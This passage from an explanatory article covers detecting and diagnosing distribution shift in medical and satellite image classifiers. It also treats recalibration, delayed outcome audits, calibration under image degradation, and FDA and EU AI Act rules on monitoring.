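If the images within each set have an average similarity of 0.6, and images from different sets also average 0.6, the result is zero. If images from different sets average 0.5 instead, the result is 0.2. To check whether a value could be due to chance, the software repeatedly shuffles the images between the two sets and recalculates the result.

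The output test was better at detecting changes in prevalence, of which the feature test detected fewer than half on average. But the output test detected under 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. With 250 mammography examinations, it detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while nearly all versions of the feature test detected at least 80%.

In the feature test, features from networks pretrained without labels detected subtle changes better than the disease classifier's own features, even when the networks had been pretrained only on everyday photographs. Training a classifier to predict a disease does little to make it represent details that do not help with that prediction.

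With 1,000 new images, the combined tests detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time. In most settings, they gave false alarms about 5% of the time, which would mean two or three a year for a hospital that tested weekly.

### Identifying the kind of shift

An operator cannot tell from an alarm alone how to respond, because different changes can shift a classifier's outputs in the same way. Its probabilities should rise if pneumonia has become more common, but they can also rise wrongly if a new scanner has made healthy lungs look cloudier.

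Applying the wrong correction can make the error worse. Suppose a new scanner doubles the odds of disease that a classifier assigns to every patient. A patient who should be assigned a 10% probability now gets 18%. If software then wrongly corrects for a rise in prevalence from 5% to 10%, it would multiply the odds by another 2.1, giving 32%.

Roschewitz and colleagues distinguish the two causes as follows:

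1. Estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs.
2. Resample the reference set, whose labels are known, so that it has this prevalence.
3. Compare the features again. If the difference has disappeared, the cause was prevalence.
4. If the difference remains, the images themselves have changed. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before resampling but match now, prevalence has changed too.

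With 500 new images, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts on average and 89% of scanner shifts. With 1,000, it correctly identified 85% of mixed shifts. The researchers created these shifts by resampling existing datasets, and real changes may be messier. The method also cannot tell a new scanner from a new kind of patient, since both change the images.

### A reversed cue that triggers no alarm

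The categories in this method leave out changes in the link between a cue and the label, which matter most for shortcuts. In another invented example, a skin clinic tells its staff to stop measuring suspicious moles, because surgeons will measure them anyway, and to put rulers beside harmless ones for future comparison.

| Per 1,000 photographs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, with ruler | 450 | 50 |
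| Malignant, no ruler | 50 | 450 |
| Benign, with ruler | 50 | 450 |
| Benign, no ruler | 450 | 50 |
| Flagged by a classifier that detects only rulers | 500 | 500 |
| Correct | 900 | 100 |

The classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, but half of the moles are still malignant and half of the photographs still contain a ruler. The distribution of outputs does not change, so the output test does not detect the failure. Quality control does not detect it either, and a detector that examines one image at a time should not flag any of the photographs, because all four kinds were in the training data.

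A feature test on the whole batch might detect the change, because rulers now accompany different moles. However, this works only if the features distinguish malignant moles from benign ones, and the difference may be too subtle for a general-purpose network to capture. If the test did raise an alarm, the identification method would probably attribute it to a change in the images, and the operator might check whether a new camera was the cause.

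### Recalibration

Recalibration changes how a classifier's scores translate into probabilities or decisions, without retraining the network. The simplest form is a new threshold, which worked reasonably well in Scotland because the classifier still ranked the women correctly.

Diagnoses usually arrive too late to be used directly to choose a threshold, so Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate instead. They aimed to keep the classifier's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. After the adjustment, the classifier met this target at one service, where it recalled 6.7% of women, but not at the other, where it recalled 10% and the human readers recalled 4.7%.

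Using the recall rate to set the threshold is risky because the rate can also rise when cancer becomes more common. Raising the threshold to restore the old rate would then cause the classifier to miss some of the additional cases. In the London study, cancer was more common among the women screened after the adjustment than among those screened before it.

Where machines run different software, each version may need its own threshold, as in Scotland. The operator then depends on the information stored with each image. The Scottish team used this information to find the cause of the jump, but it is not always reliable. Selby and colleagues found that one field X-ray departments use to record the direction of view did so for only 56.5% of images and would have mislabelled some side views as frontal.

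Recalibration cannot correct the order in which a classifier ranks images. When rulers appear mostly beside harmless moles instead of cancers, the ruler classifier's AUC is 0.10, and any threshold low enough to catch the cancers also flags most of the harmless moles.

### Auditing outcomes when labels arrive late

Comparing predictions with confirmed diagnoses would expose the reversed rulers, because accuracy would fall sharply, but confirmation can take years. British women attend breast screening every three years, so a cancer that everyone missed may be found only at the next visit or when symptoms appear.

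An early audit can therefore be much too favourable. Kelly and colleagues found that the classifier's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at the original screening, but 54.1% when they counted every cancer found within 39 months. The lower figure was still higher than the first human reader's 43.7%.

Labels are also not missing at random, because patients whom neither the doctors nor the classifier suspect rarely have a biopsy. An audit of biopsied patients therefore leaves out cases that both missed. A classifier that relies on rulers in the images is especially likely to miss such cases. A hospital could find some of them sooner by arranging extra readings for a random sample of cleared patients, but this would be expensive when the disease is rare.

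Checking performance in small groups takes even longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity in a subgroup to within five percentage points takes 150–200 cancers found at screening. Their two services found 73 in about eight weeks. At that rate, collecting enough cases from a subgroup with a tenth of the cancers would take three to four years, and the machines may have changed again by then. A group defined by a misleading cue could be even smaller, and so take longer to check.

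### Detecting unfamiliar satellite images

Satellite operators have a similar problem on a larger scale, because field measurements may be years old or absent. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, propose TARDIS, which estimates whether a new image is unlike the training data. It leaves the original model unchanged and needs no labels for the new images:

1. Run the model on some training images and on a sample of new images, and record the activity in one of its layers.
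2. Group all the images into clusters with similar activity.
3. Label a cluster "unfamiliar" if training images make up less than a set share of it, such as 10%.
4. Train a simple classifier to predict these labels, and use it on all further images.

The researchers tested TARDIS on 17 artificial shifts, such as training on western Europe and testing on eastern Europe, or leaving out one type of land cover. In 13 of them, its AUC was statistically indistinguishable from that of a detector trained with the true labels. Its AUC was 0.89 for eastern Europe, 1.00 for sea and lakes, and only 0.56 for motorways and other highways. The detector trained with true labels did little better on highways, at 0.63, so the model's activations may contain little information about what makes a highway image different.

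In the paper's comparison with five other methods, TARDIS has the highest average AUC both for changed places and conditions (0.98) and for new types of land cover (0.95). However, the individual results for TARDIS average only about 0.95 and 0.88, so its lead over the other methods is doubtful.

Ekim and colleagues also applied TARDIS worldwide to a model that outlines farm fields. The detector tended to mark deserts and polar regions as unfamiliar, which is sensible but not very useful, because few people need field maps there. More usefully, the field model also tended to perform poorly in countries where the detector's scores were less clear-cut, such as Portugal, Cambodia and Vietnam. Once the model's activity has been recorded, classifying all of mainland Africa would take under four hours on one graphics processor.

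TARDIS detects unfamiliar activity inside a model, so it can miss a shortcut in familiar surroundings. If a damage model overlooks a collapsed house in an otherwise intact street, its internal activity, which is all TARDIS uses, may hardly reflect the damage.

### Does confidence fall when the images get worse?

An operator might hope to manage without a separate detector by sending the classifier's least confident answers to a person. This requires the classifier to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A common measure of miscalibration sorts the answers into bands by confidence and calculates

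calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × |accuracy − average confidence|)

If every answer has 90% confidence and 60% are correct, the error is 0.30.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured calibration in 16 pretrained networks. About half were geospatial foundation models, and most of the rest were pretrained on everyday photographs. The researchers froze each network, trained a small output layer on clear images, and tested it on images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. On clear images from four land-cover and scene datasets, the geospatial models had a calibration error of 0.034, about the same as the general ones (0.038).

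At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Confidence fell much less, and calibration error rose to 0.40 for the geospatial models and 0.24 for the general ones. The geospatial models were also more overconfident under noise and blur. Their internal features changed less as the images deteriorated, which may have kept their confidence high, but the two groups also differ in size and design.

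The usual correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. With two categories and a constant of 2, for example, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. The researchers chose the constant using clear images, as an operator would normally have to, and it did not help on cloudy ones, where the geospatial models' error went from 0.400 to 0.403. A different output layer roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

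Withholding the least confident 10% of answers also stopped helping as the images got worse, because many of the wrong answers were confident. Low confidence is therefore a poor sign of this kind of shift. However, the simulated damage was severe, and an ordinary cloud filter would remove many such images before classification. The researchers also did not test fully fine-tuned networks, which might behave differently. A misleading cue in a clear image is a separate problem, because the cue itself can make the classifier more confident.

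### What the rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image classifiers as devices, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission. Since a December 2022 change in the law, manufacturers can instead have a *predetermined change control plan* authorised in advance. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that these plans describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, a plan could set out how the manufacturer will adjust thresholds after a scanner update. Kelly and colleagues expect such plans to support the continuous monitoring they found necessary.

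A broader FDA draft from January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI device. It recommends that manufacturers describe where their data came from, report performance for relevant subgroups and plan to monitor the device after release. Like other FDA guidance, these documents are not binding.

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess. The data used to train and test a system must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must reflect where and how the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. Developers must document where the data came from and check it for biases that could affect health or safety. Systems must be accurate and robust throughout their life, and developers must monitor them after sale. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance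 for specific groups of people.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the duties for a list of stand-alone high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duties for other high-risk systems start in August 2028, the date the European Commission had proposed for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

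The amendments did not change the data requirements for the stand-alone uses. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the reforms mostly cosmetic and argues that they gave people more time to comply without fixing the law's excessive requirements. Most satellite mapping is not on the high-risk list, and the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it will do little to stop classifiers from relying on the background in radar images of tanks.

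The EU duty to consider the setting of use could cover differences between hospitals and scanners, but the Act does not explicitly require accuracy figures for each scanner or software version. Accuracy figures by age and sex would not have revealed the problem in Scotland, where the recall rate depended on the machine's software. They would not reveal a classifier's reliance on rulers either, unless rulers were much more common in one of the groups.
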